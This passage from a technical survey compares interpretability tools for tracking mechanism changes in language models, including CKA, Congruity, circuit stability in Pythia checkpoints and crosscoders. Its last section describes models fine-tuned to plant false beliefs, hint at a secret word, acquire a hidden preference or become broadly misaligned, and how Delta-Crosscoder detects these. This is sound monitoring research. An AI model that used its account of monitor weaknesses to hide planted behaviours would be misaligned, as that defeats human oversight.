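CCA registers the swap equally well at every size, but it would react just as strongly if the second direction held only noise.

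CKA and the Procrustes distance can also show a large difference when the computation is the same. Suppose the network keeps both facts but stores the second one ten times as strongly, and the next layer's weights on it shrink to a tenth. The computation is unchanged, but CKA drops to 0.71 and the Procrustes distance rises to 0.45. Both measures score this harmless rescaling as a far larger change than the real one.

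### Scoring measures against differences in behaviour

The example is extreme, and real layers may behave differently. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested the measures on the language model BERT. The paper started from the expectation that a measure should find little difference between networks that differ only in their random seed, and a large difference when a layer loses information that matters.

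PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to important directions, failed the first test. It scored layer 7 of one network as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better and distinguished layer 7 of the second network from layers 4 and 10 of the first. The Procrustes distance performed between the two, separating layers once they were four or five apart.

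For the second test, they deleted a layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They began with the smallest and counted the loss as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. A probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative showed how much information had gone. On the last layer, it was 80% accurate before any deletion, and chance was 50%:

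| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The worked example shows CKA's weakness. Ding and colleagues explain it by comparing two layers that have the same main directions but different strengths along them. In this case, the Procrustes distance adds up squared differences in strength, while CKA depends on products of squared strengths, so the few strongest directions dominate CKA.

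They then turned these expectations into a score. For a collection of networks or layers, they chose the one with the best accuracy on some task as the reference. They measured how far each of the others fell short of it and how far away each was according to a similarity measure. A good measure should rank the others in the same order as the gaps in accuracy. The table shows the rank correlations for five of the tests on language models:

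| What varied | Accuracy the distances should follow | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe on a question-answering task | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
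| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Procrustes distance was never far from the best, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. None of the measures was much use on the last two tests.

The third row is the closest to a hidden change of mechanism. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on sentences that defeat the shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers computed the distances from ordinary sentences only, so the activations contained some trace of a difference that ordinary accuracy did not reveal. This result also qualifies the first test, because some of the variation between seeds was a real difference in how the networks work.

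This way of scoring has an important gap for tracking mechanisms because its ground truth is a difference in accuracy. If a sorting network and a duplicate-counting network solve the list task equally well, that difference is zero, and a measure that correctly separated them would score worse.

### Picking out the right architecture

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare artificial networks with brain recordings and treat the best match as the best model of the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether this procedure would find the right model if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew, and compared it with six candidates, including one with the same architecture, usually trained from a different seed. Three candidates were convolutional networks,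 which apply the same small filter across an image. The others were a recurrent network, a transformer and a mixer, which uses fully connected layers to combine information from different image patches.

Researchers tested two similarity measures on 3,200 images of synthetic objects, using 3,000 randomly chosen units from each target layer. One was a linear regression that predicts each target unit from a candidate's activations. It chose the right architecture for most target layers, but not for several layers of three networks. It matched some layers of ResNet18, a purely feedforward network, best to the recurrent CORnet-S, which would have led a neuroscientist to infer feedback connections that were not there. The other measure, CKA, ranked the right architecture first for every target, though some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. The gap between right and wrong candidates widened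 when the researchers included all the units.

Han and colleagues also found that the choice of inputs affected how well the right candidate could be told apart from the wrong ones. They measured this with an identifiability index, which is the right candidate's score minus the average score of the wrong ones, divided by the sum of the two. If the right candidate scores 0.9 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. For every target, the index was higher for realistic images than for images of texture and noise. Comparing checkpoints on unusual inputs could similarly make them look more alike than they are.

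A harder version left out the exact architecture and tested only whether the measures could identify the target as a convolutional network or a transformer. The candidates were 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, and the three targets had 54 layers in all. CKA showed no significant difference between the two classes in 15 of those layers, and regression showed none in 10.

Small transformers with the same architecture can learn either the Clock or the Pizza method for modular addition, so even a perfect score on this test would not mean that a measure can detect one method replacing the other.

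*ReSi* (2024) widened the comparison to 24 measures and six tests, on networks for graphs, text and images. It presents its results as guidance on choosing a measure for a given domain, architecture or purpose, which implies that a good result in one setting isn't a reason to use a measure in another. It doesn't cover the effects of preprocessing and parameter choices, which can matter a great deal. In the worked example, the Procrustes distance is 2 or 0.02 depending on whether the activations were normalised first.

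### How many inputs, neurons and training examples

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) notes that the ordinary estimate of CKA from a limited number of inputs is too high, especially when there are fewer inputs than neurons. By a rough calculation, two sets of random, unrelated activations with p neurons each and n inputs score about p/(n + p). With 768 neurons, that is 0.79 for 200 inputs and 0.03 for 25,000. A researcher who used 200 inputs could therefore conclude that two unrelated checkpoints are quite similar.

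A corrected estimator removes most of this error. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* checked its version by shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two networks, so that any remaining similarity must be an artefact. The remaining similarity was at most 0.00054. The same check takes almost no compute when comparing checkpoints.

Using only some of a layer's neurons has the opposite effect. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a widely used estimator then gives too low a value on average, by a factor of about

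1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

where Q is the number of neurons sampled from each network and γ is roughly the number of dimensions over which its activations spread. If both networks spread over 100 dimensions and the researcher samples 100 neurons from each, the factor is about 0.5, and a true CKA of 0.9 appears as 0.45. This is a particular risk for work on training, because γ can change from one checkpoint to the next. The score would then drift even if the true similarity stayed constant.

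*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance, so no correction can remove the bias entirely. It proposes a different distance that does have an unbiased estimator. The proof is consistent with the success of the corrected estimator. CKA is a ratio, and a ratio can be biased even if the estimates that go into it are not.

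The amount of training data also affects how similar two networks become. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. They derived a formula for the correlation between the hidden layers of two-layer linear networks. When the signal and the noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.67 with three times as many. The correlation is lowest around the point where the network has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly. Simulations with nonlinear networks and real data showed the same dip. They used a measure based on which inputs are neighbours, because they consider CKA unsuitable for strongly curved representations.

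Both networks in such a pair are learning the same rule, so low similarity between them doesn't indicate a different algorithm. A control pair can therefore set a misleading threshold if its networks were trained on more or fewer examples than the networks under test.

### Equal functions, unequal representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Many sets of weights produce the same outputs, but the hidden layers differ, and so do the results of linear probes and similarity analysis.

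Suppose two networks each take two unrelated numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output x₁. The first network's hidden layer is (x₁, 0). The second's is (x₁, x₂), and its output layer ignores x₂. If x₁ and x₂ have equal variance, CKA between the hidden layers is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a probe can read x₂ from only the second. Whether the networks use different mechanisms depends on whether the unused copy of x₂ counts as part of the mechanism. Most definitions of a circuit would exclude it.

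*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) generalises the point by treating similarity of representations as similarity on one very demanding task, reconstructing the whole input. Two layers that are similar on this task are also similar on every other task that depends on the input. Similarity on a less demanding task does not guarantee similarity on reconstruction, because two networks can keep what the task requires while discarding different irrelevant details. A low representational similarity score may therefore reflect only differences in those details.

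### Six algorithms for one task

The tests so far lack networks that do the same task equally well with different, known algorithms. The list task supplies them. The six programs that Sun and Toneva wrote for it work like this on the list 3, 1, 2:

| Program | Method | Result for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort, subtract neighbours, check that the differences are equal | 1, 2, 3, then 1, 1 |
| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each entry's position, check that the sums are equal | 3, 2, 1, then 3, 3, 3 |
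| 3 | Sort, add the reversed list, check that the sums are equal | 1, 2, 3, then 4, 4, 4 |
| 4 | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd |
| 5 | Look for equal entries, then compare sums of neighbours | no equal entries |
| 6 | Replace each entry with the number of smaller entries, look for repeats | 2, 0, 1 |

(As described, program 1 would also accept a list that repeats one number ten times, since all its differences are zero. Random lists almost never look like that.)

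They used SIIT to train 100 variants of each program, with two to six layers, two to eight attention heads and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. They chose this wide range so that a measure that mostly detects size or shape would fail.

Their distance between two networks is neither CKA nor Procrustes. It joins the activations of all of a network's layers into one long vector, H₁ or H₂, and finds the linear map that best predicts each from the other:

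d = max( min ‖A·H₁ − H₂‖, min ‖H₁ − B·H₂‖ )

The maps A and B are not allowed to lengthen any vector. Taking the larger error matters when one network contains everything in the other and more, because prediction is then easy in one direction but hard in the other.

### The Congruity procedure

Sun and Toneva do not interpret this distance directly. Their procedure, called Congruity, uses it only to ask whether a network is closer to a relative or to a stranger:

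1. Draw two networks that follow the first algorithm and two that follow the second.
2. Run all four on the same inputs and collect their activations.
3. Take one network from the first pair. Score 1 if it is at least as close to its partner as to a network from the second pair, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same for a network from the second pair.
5. Repeat many times, and call the two average scores p₁ and p₂.
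6. Report 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the algorithms are the same, partners and strangers are interchangeable, so both averages are about 0.5 and the congruity is about 1. If the algorithms are different and the distance detects the difference, partners are always closer than strangers, so both averages are 1 and the congruity is 0. For example, averages of 0.98 and 0.97 give a congruity of 0.05.

On the list task, variants of the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the two that look for duplicates. A congruity of 0.01 means that partners were closer in about 99.5% of comparisons, and 0.43 corresponds to about 78%. The measure therefore separated the two broad methods almost perfectly and also detected the steps that the sorters share. The 0.43 average may overstate that overlap. If it includes the four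 comparisons of a sorting program with itself, and each is close to 1, the average between different sorters is only about 0.24.

All the networks are highly accurate, so differences in behaviour can't explain these results. This is the best evidence so far that a similarity measure can tell algorithms apart. Its main limitation is that SIIT placed each program's variables in chosen components. Networks that learn the same algorithms without that constraint may vary more, which would make partners harder to recognise.

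### Why many pairs work better than one

A distance of 0.4 between one sorter and one duplicate counter is hard to interpret by itself, because two sorters might be 0.5 apart if one has 32 dimensions and the other 2,048, or 0.1 apart if they happen to be alike. Comparing distances between networks that share an algorithm with distances between networks that don't provides a scale, and repeating this with many networks averages out the peculiarities of any one of them.

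It also helps with small but important changes. In the worked example, replacing the weak direction barely changed CKA. If networks with the same algorithm differed by less than that, every comparison would still be correct and the congruity would be 0. If they differed by more, the replacement could not be distinguished from the ordinary differences between them.

A further reason to compare sets is that one network can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits. Sun and Toneva therefore call two algorithms equivalent when the same networks can implement both. They prove that the distance between the two sets of networks is at least

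(d − slack) / (L + 1)

where d is the distance between the activations of two networks, one for each algorithm. The slack covers differences in their outputs and how imperfectly their activations and outputs predict each other, and L limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations. A large difference in activations is thus evidence for different algorithms. The matching upper limit is weaker, because it adds the spread of each set to d. If networks with the same algorithm vary widely, two similar sets of activations prove little.

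The final formula can also score two different algorithms as identical, because it adds p₁ and p₂ together. Suppose the networks for one algorithm are nearly identical, while those for another are scattered widely around them. A network of the first kind is always closer to its partner, so p₁ is 1. A network of the second kind could always be closer to the networks in the middle than to its partner, so p₂ would be 0. The congruity would then be 1, the value for identical algorithms. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal the difference.

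### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva also applied the procedure to pretrained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They used the name task, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier circuit studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share a different one.

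Training 100 variants of each of these models is impractical, so Sun and Toneva made variants by altering attention heads outside the known circuit, which the task doesn't use. They replaced the outputs of these heads with those from a sentence in which the names were swapped. This gave ten variants per model, which they compared on 200 sentences. The average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters was unexpectedly close to GPT-2 medium, and the one with 410 million was unexpectedly close to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can only guess at the reason.

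This result agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but the test is much weaker than the list task. The two model families come from different organisations and differ in training data and architecture, so a measure that recognised only the family would give the same pattern. A decisive test would compare two models from one family that use different algorithms. The labels are also less certain because they come from reverse-engineered circuits.

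The last experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The congruity was 0.48 for all tokens together and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva expected the higher values because they consider both kinds of token to be matters of grammar. But this experiment had no known answer, so it is hard to say what 0.48 means.

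### Finished models, not checkpoints

All of these comparisons are between finished models. Applying Congruity to a training run would require variants of every checkpoint. For the pretrained models, the variants came from altering heads outside the circuit. But while a network is replacing one mechanism with another, the circuit is changing, so a head that doesn't matter at step 10,000 may matter at step 12,000. The researcher would have to identify the unused heads again at each checkpoint, and errors in doing so would look like changes in the algorithm.

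The variants may also not differ from each other in the way that checkpoints do. Altering a few unused heads leaves the rest of the network unchanged, while thousands of training steps shift all of its weights slightly. Two checkpoints that run the same algorithm could therefore be further apart than the variants of either one, and the congruity would fall towards 0. Control runs would show how often this happens.

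With the planted swap from sorting to counting, a tester could avoid both problems by first fully training a set of sorters and a set of counters, as Sun and Toneva did, and then measuring which set each checkpoint is closer to. No checkpoint would need variants of its own. This works only when the tester knows both algorithms in advance, and a checkpoint that runs both at once might not be close to either set.

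## How far the results carry over to large pretrained models

Almost all the known answers so far come from artificial activations or from networks with at most a few million weights. The models people want to monitor have billions, so a tool's score on a testbed is useful only if it predicts how well the tool will work on those models.

As with compiled models, a tool's failure on a testbed is more informative than its success, because the testbed usually satisfies the tool's assumptions by construction. If an autoencoder misses planted features in SynthSAEBench, where every activation is a sum of a few directions, it is unlikely to find their counterparts in a language model, where activations may not have that structure.

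Some failures come from the testbed and should not be assumed to carry over to pretrained models. For instance, gradient-based circuit methods did poorly on InterpBench, but its models have unusually small gradients. Tests on pretrained models have not settled whether these methods are worse than others. They were among the best circuit finders in *MIB*, whose main tests use ordinary language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that they did worse in the larger Pythia models. At equal circuit size, circuits from the gradient-based EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while those from ACDC recovered 79–99%.

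### Toy findings that reappear in larger models

Several weaknesses that researchers first saw in small networks also appear in larger ones. Probes could read bracket depth from Jiang's transformers at the first checkpoint, which made depth useless for dating a transition. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found the same in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Before any training, a linear probe explained 86% of the variation in depth. The model did have to learn the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket, and the share of its variation that a probe explained rose from 3% to 68% during training.

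They also found redundancy among the eight attention heads in the first layer. Deleting all eight changed the model's predictions far more than deleting each one separately would suggest. A tool that deletes one head at a time would underestimate the importance of such a group, as it would in the small induction-head networks.

The results for autoencoders are similar. On planted features, they did worse than probes that had the correct labels. *MIB* includes a test of how well methods locate a quantity that a language model uses for a task. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled interventions to learn the directions that carry the quantity. Autoencoder features did no better than the layer's individual neurons.

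These agreements may be a biased sample, since researchers have less reason to publish a toy result that doesn't reappear in a large model. There are also good reasons to expect the tools to perform worse on large models. A network trained on the list task does nothing else, while a language model uses the same heads and layers for thousands of tasks. A new mechanism for one of those tasks would change a tiny share of the activations, and replacing a direction that carries 1% of the total barely changes CKA.

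The results also depend on the inputs. Ji and colleagues ranked the components of Pythia-1B at the end of training, once by a measure based on the loss around the current weights and once by how much deleting each component changed the predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although the model and method were the same.

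The control run is the hardest part to reproduce with a large model. A tester can train dozens of small networks whose mechanism stays fixed, but repeating a large model's pretraining costs as much as the original run, and even then nobody would know whether the mechanism had stayed fixed.

### Faithfulness instead of a known circuit

Without a known circuit, researchers usually ask whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that the model still performs the task when only the circuit works normally. *MIB* uses this test on four pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to an 8-billion-weight Llama model. For a circuit C in a model N, faithfulness is

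f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. If the margins are 3 for the full model, −1 for the disabled one and 2 for the circuit, f is 3/4. The benchmark's designers measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that the choice of size doesn't decide the comparison.

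A fifth model was trained, following InterpBench, to have a known circuit for the name task, and methods were scored on it by the area under the ROC curve.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a method found the intended circuit. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network perfectly, so all of them would have a faithfulness of 1. Only the fifth model can show whether a method found the intended circuit, but it covers one task. If a method did well on the four ordinary models and badly on the fifth, researchers would have no rule for deciding which result to trust.

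Neither score measures what a component computes, an objection that *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* makes to existing benchmarks in general. Both scores could therefore stay the same if a planted swap gave the same heads a new algorithm.

### Following circuits through Pythia's checkpoints

Pythia is a common choice for studies of real training because its training data and 154 checkpoints for every model size are public. Each model trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens. Eleven of the checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps.

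Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their four tasks included the name task and "greater-than", in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint they scored every connection with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then measured how strongly the heads in the circuit behaved like types described in earlier studies, such as name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it.

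The heads that did these jobs changed over training, sometimes late in the run. A head that moved names at one checkpoint might do so weakly or not at all at a later one, while the model's performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues conclude that, for the name task, the algorithm stayed the same while the heads carrying it out changed. If so, a tool that compares lists of heads would wrongly report a change in the algorithm each time one head took over from another.

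They tested each circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations outside it with those from a different input, and they confirmed that the expected head types were part of the circuits by intervening on individual paths. These causal tests give better evidence than a probe would. But the head types came from circuits that people had reverse-engineered in other models, so the method is best at recognising known algorithms and could easily overlook a new one that used similar heads.

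One result from Tigges and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a simple account of stability. Successor heads, which turn an item into the next one in a sequence ("Thursday" into "Friday"), contribute to the greater-than task. Their combined score fell later in training, but performance didn't. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing, each with a larger effect. The model may instead have come to rely on something else.

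Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can date changes in these models. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, which at 2.1 million tokens per step is roughly steps 950 to 3,800. Only three saved checkpoints fall in that range. A tool tested on Pythia could be off by several hundred steps in the most interesting period, and no one could tell.

### Circuits that differ in an unchanged network

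To interpret a change in a circuit, a researcher has to know how much the extraction method's output varies when the network stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this for ACDC in five Pythia models while studying a different question. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common words, and added a control set that sampled words in proportion to their frequency in the training data. They ran three independent extractions for each combination of model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

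Performance hardly depended on the band. Every model except the smallest was at least 92.9% accurate on all of them. The circuits did differ. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either:

| Model | Same band, new sample of words | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
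| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The gap between the columns is statistically reliable but tiny. The first column matters more for tracking training. In the largest model, two circuits for the same task, from the same weights and the same kind of input, had an overlap of 0.385. Circuits of equal size with that overlap share only about 56% of their connections. An overlap this low between two checkpoints would therefore not be evidence of a change. The overlap also tends to fall as the models grow, so a threshold that works on a small model would produce false alarms on a larger one.

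Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between bands mattered. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found only for one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The average gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. Connections labelled "rare words only" therefore helped almost as much with common words. The authors call this phantom specialisation.

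A result like this could also mean that the test can't detect real differences. The paper made good use of toy models to check this. It trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one. Deleting components confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network in six of these models. The test then found differences in both structure and function, as it should have.

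The control makes the null result more convincing, though copying and recalling are probably much easier to tell apart than two versions of copying would be. Transfer between the frequency bands was also incomplete. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found on rare words reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models, which fits their view that rare words do not need a special mechanism.

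The same test would work on checkpoints. A researcher could apply the list of connections found at step 10,000 to the network at step 20,000 and see whether that network can still do the task. Each network would keep its own weights, so the test would pass the rotation control that splicing fails. It could not detect a new algorithm that used the same connections, and it would signal a change when the same algorithm moved to different heads.

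Repeated extractions need a lot of compute. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 each. At that average, three extractions at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take over 4,500 GPU-hours for one task and one model. Methods that need less compute, such as EAP-IG, make the full series practical, which is why Tigges and colleagues used one. Combining extractions helps with the noise. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections found in most runs, accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Similarly, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on methods submitted to *MIB*, lists combining methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions among the most effective strategies for finding circuits.

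### Feature dictionaries across checkpoints

Feature dictionaries have the same problem with repeatability. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with SAE-Track, which trains an autoencoder on the first checkpoint and then starts each later autoencoder from the previous one. The later autoencoders need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and feature 500 at one checkpoint starts from feature 500 at the one before.

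They justify this with a proof that activations move only slightly in one training step if the learning rate is small enough. But they apply it to Pythia's checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the guarantee is up to 1,000 times looser.

The main result is that most features form gradually. For each feature in the final autoencoder, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activate it most and measured how similar the network's activations for those inputs were to one another at every earlier checkpoint. They then subtracted the similarity for randomly chosen inputs to get a score for how far the feature had formed. Features for a single word, such as "century", scored high from the start, while the scores of features for a broader concept, such as user authentication in code, mostly rose smoothly.

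Starting each autoencoder from the previous one could by itself make change look smooth. The paper's appendices compare the results with those from conventionally trained autoencoders and check that the convergence is not an artefact of the method. The score on the network's own activations is fairly safe from this problem because it uses the final autoencoder only to choose the inputs. But choosing inputs this way means the score misses any feature that disappeared before the end of training, as do the restricted and excluded losses in modular addition.

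Xu and colleagues also found that feature directions kept moving after the features' meaning had settled, and stabilised only late in training. The rotation control imitates this harmless drift in an extreme form. In a real run, a tool that matches features by direction would therefore keep reporting changes in features that still respond to the same things.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) avoided the matching problem by training crosscoders on checkpoints of three language models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the similarity of activations shifted. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

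The lengths of a feature's directions don't show whether the model uses it, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much removing the feature at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the grammatical word. A feature's relative indirect effect (RelIE) at a checkpoint is its share of the total:

RelIE = |effect at this checkpoint| / sum of |effects| at all compared checkpoints

If removing a feature has effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints, its RelIE values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One Pythia feature for the plural ending "-ists" had values of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so it mattered mainly at the first two checkpoints. A preposition detector had values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

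This ratio improves on comparing lengths, but it can be misleading. Because it uses absolute values, a feature that helped by 0.2 early and hurt by 0.2 later would look equally shared. Tiny effects can also produce extreme ratios, although Bayazit and colleagues limit this by examining only the ten most influential features at each checkpoint.

The crosscoders were checked by training with three random seeds, comparing the results for three checkpoints with those for pairs, and testing the scores by removing features. None of these checks uses two checkpoints that are known to share a mechanism, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. One feature for the word piece "man" had values of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The model may have stopped using this feature and then started again, but without such a control, the low middle value could also come from the crosscoder. The timing is also imprecise, because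 a feature that appears only at the last Pythia checkpoint could have formed at any point in the preceding 282 billion tokens, about 94% of the run.

### Comparing a component with the rest of the network

Ji and colleagues asked whether the loss around a component's weights could show when the component becomes important, without anyone first working out what it does. To check the method against a different kind of control, they identified a bracket-closing circuit in Pythia-1B using interventions alone. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers, arranged in five stages that encode the token, update a stack of open brackets, read the required type, choose the bracket and shape the final prediction.

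The evidence for this circuit is stronger than for most circuits in pretrained models. Removing the directions that hold the stack cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%. However, the model is not very good at the task, partly because it often opens a new bracket where it could close one.

They then computed the Fisher trace of every component at all 154 checkpoints, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are, on average, to small random changes in the component's weights. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of deleting the component, after controlling for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

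Each component's Fisher trace correlated about as strongly with the typical deletion effect across the whole model (0.50) as with the component's own deletion effect. Its correlation with the deletion effect of another component chosen at random was 0.26. The measure mostly follows a trend that all the components share, so it can show that the model is changing but is much worse at showing where.

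A second quantity, the gain Fisher, was specific to each component. It measures how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, and it closely followed the effect of deleting the component (0.97). This agreement is unsurprising, because deleting a component means scaling its output to zero.

They tested whether a measure of how strongly two components interact follows the extra effect of deleting both together, using 43 pairs within the circuit and 43 matched control pairs. The median correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 for the circuit pairs across three sets of inputs, and 0.05 for the controls. The difference is in the right direction, but correlations this weak would not support a conclusion about any single pair. The controls help to show whether a measure picks out the right place, but they don't show how often it would report a change at the wrong time,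 because they are pairs of components rather than training runs in which nothing changed.

### Converting a model to fill in blanks

As a testbed, further training of a finished model falls between ordinary pretraining and a planted swap, because researchers know the starting model and what they did to it. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies models that first learned to predict the next word and then to fill in masked words anywhere in a text. It compares Dream with the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with its original, LLaMA-2-7B.

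For each task, they took 500 examples that both models got right and kept the 1,000 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. They measured the overlap between the two sets and the average layer of the circuit, weighted by importance. For example, if layer 2 has an importance of 1 and layer 10 has an importance of 3, the weighted average is 8.

| Task | Models | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
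|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

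In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, so every step depends on the end result. Filling in a missing phrase depends on the text on both sides. In these two tasks, the important connections moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs of models. In the name task, where the answer depends only on the preceding text, the important connections stayed in the late layers. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old computation where it still suits the task and reorganises it elsewhere.

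The shift in layers supports this quite well. It persisted across resampled prompts and different numbers of retained connections. The greater-than task fits less well, since its circuit moved four to six layers earlier even though the answer depends only on preceding text. The overlaps are harder to interpret. Even in the name task, where the old computation supposedly survives, the overlap was at most 0.193, and in one pair the missing-phrase task scored higher than that. A baseline for these scores is the overlap between two circuits from the same model on different prompts, which was well below 1 in the largest Pythia model.

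The comparison also can't show what caused the change, because the conversion altered the training objective, the data and how the model reads its input all at once. Kong and colleagues attribute the differences to the conversion as a whole. Continuing to train the original model on the same data with its old objective would have helped separate these causes.

### Planted changes in models with billions of weights

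Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a large model by fine-tuning it on a narrow dataset. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) redesigned the crosscoder for such models. The version with reserved features had done poorly on them.

Narrow fine-tuning makes the crosscoder's pull towards shared features worse, because it changes the activations very little. If a shared feature has a strength of 10 and fine-tuning adds a new one with a strength of 0.5, leaving out the shared feature costs a squared error of 100 in each model, and leaving out the new one costs 0.25 in one model. Delta-Crosscoder adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations:

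‖(b − a) − (D_b − D_a)·z‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, D_a and D_b hold the feature directions in each model, and z contains only the coefficients of the features that the design reserves for differences. Any part of the activations that both models share cancels in b − a, so the small change no longer competes with it. Kassem and colleagues also trained on answers written by both models, which makes the differences more frequent.

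They tested it on ten fine-tuned models with between 1 and 9 billion weights. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas. One had learned to hint at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The other six had trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which made them behave badly more generally. For each model, they took the three features that were most clearly specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted the model as solved if strengthening or weakening one of these features changed the behaviour as expected and the inputs that most activated that feature also matched the behaviour.

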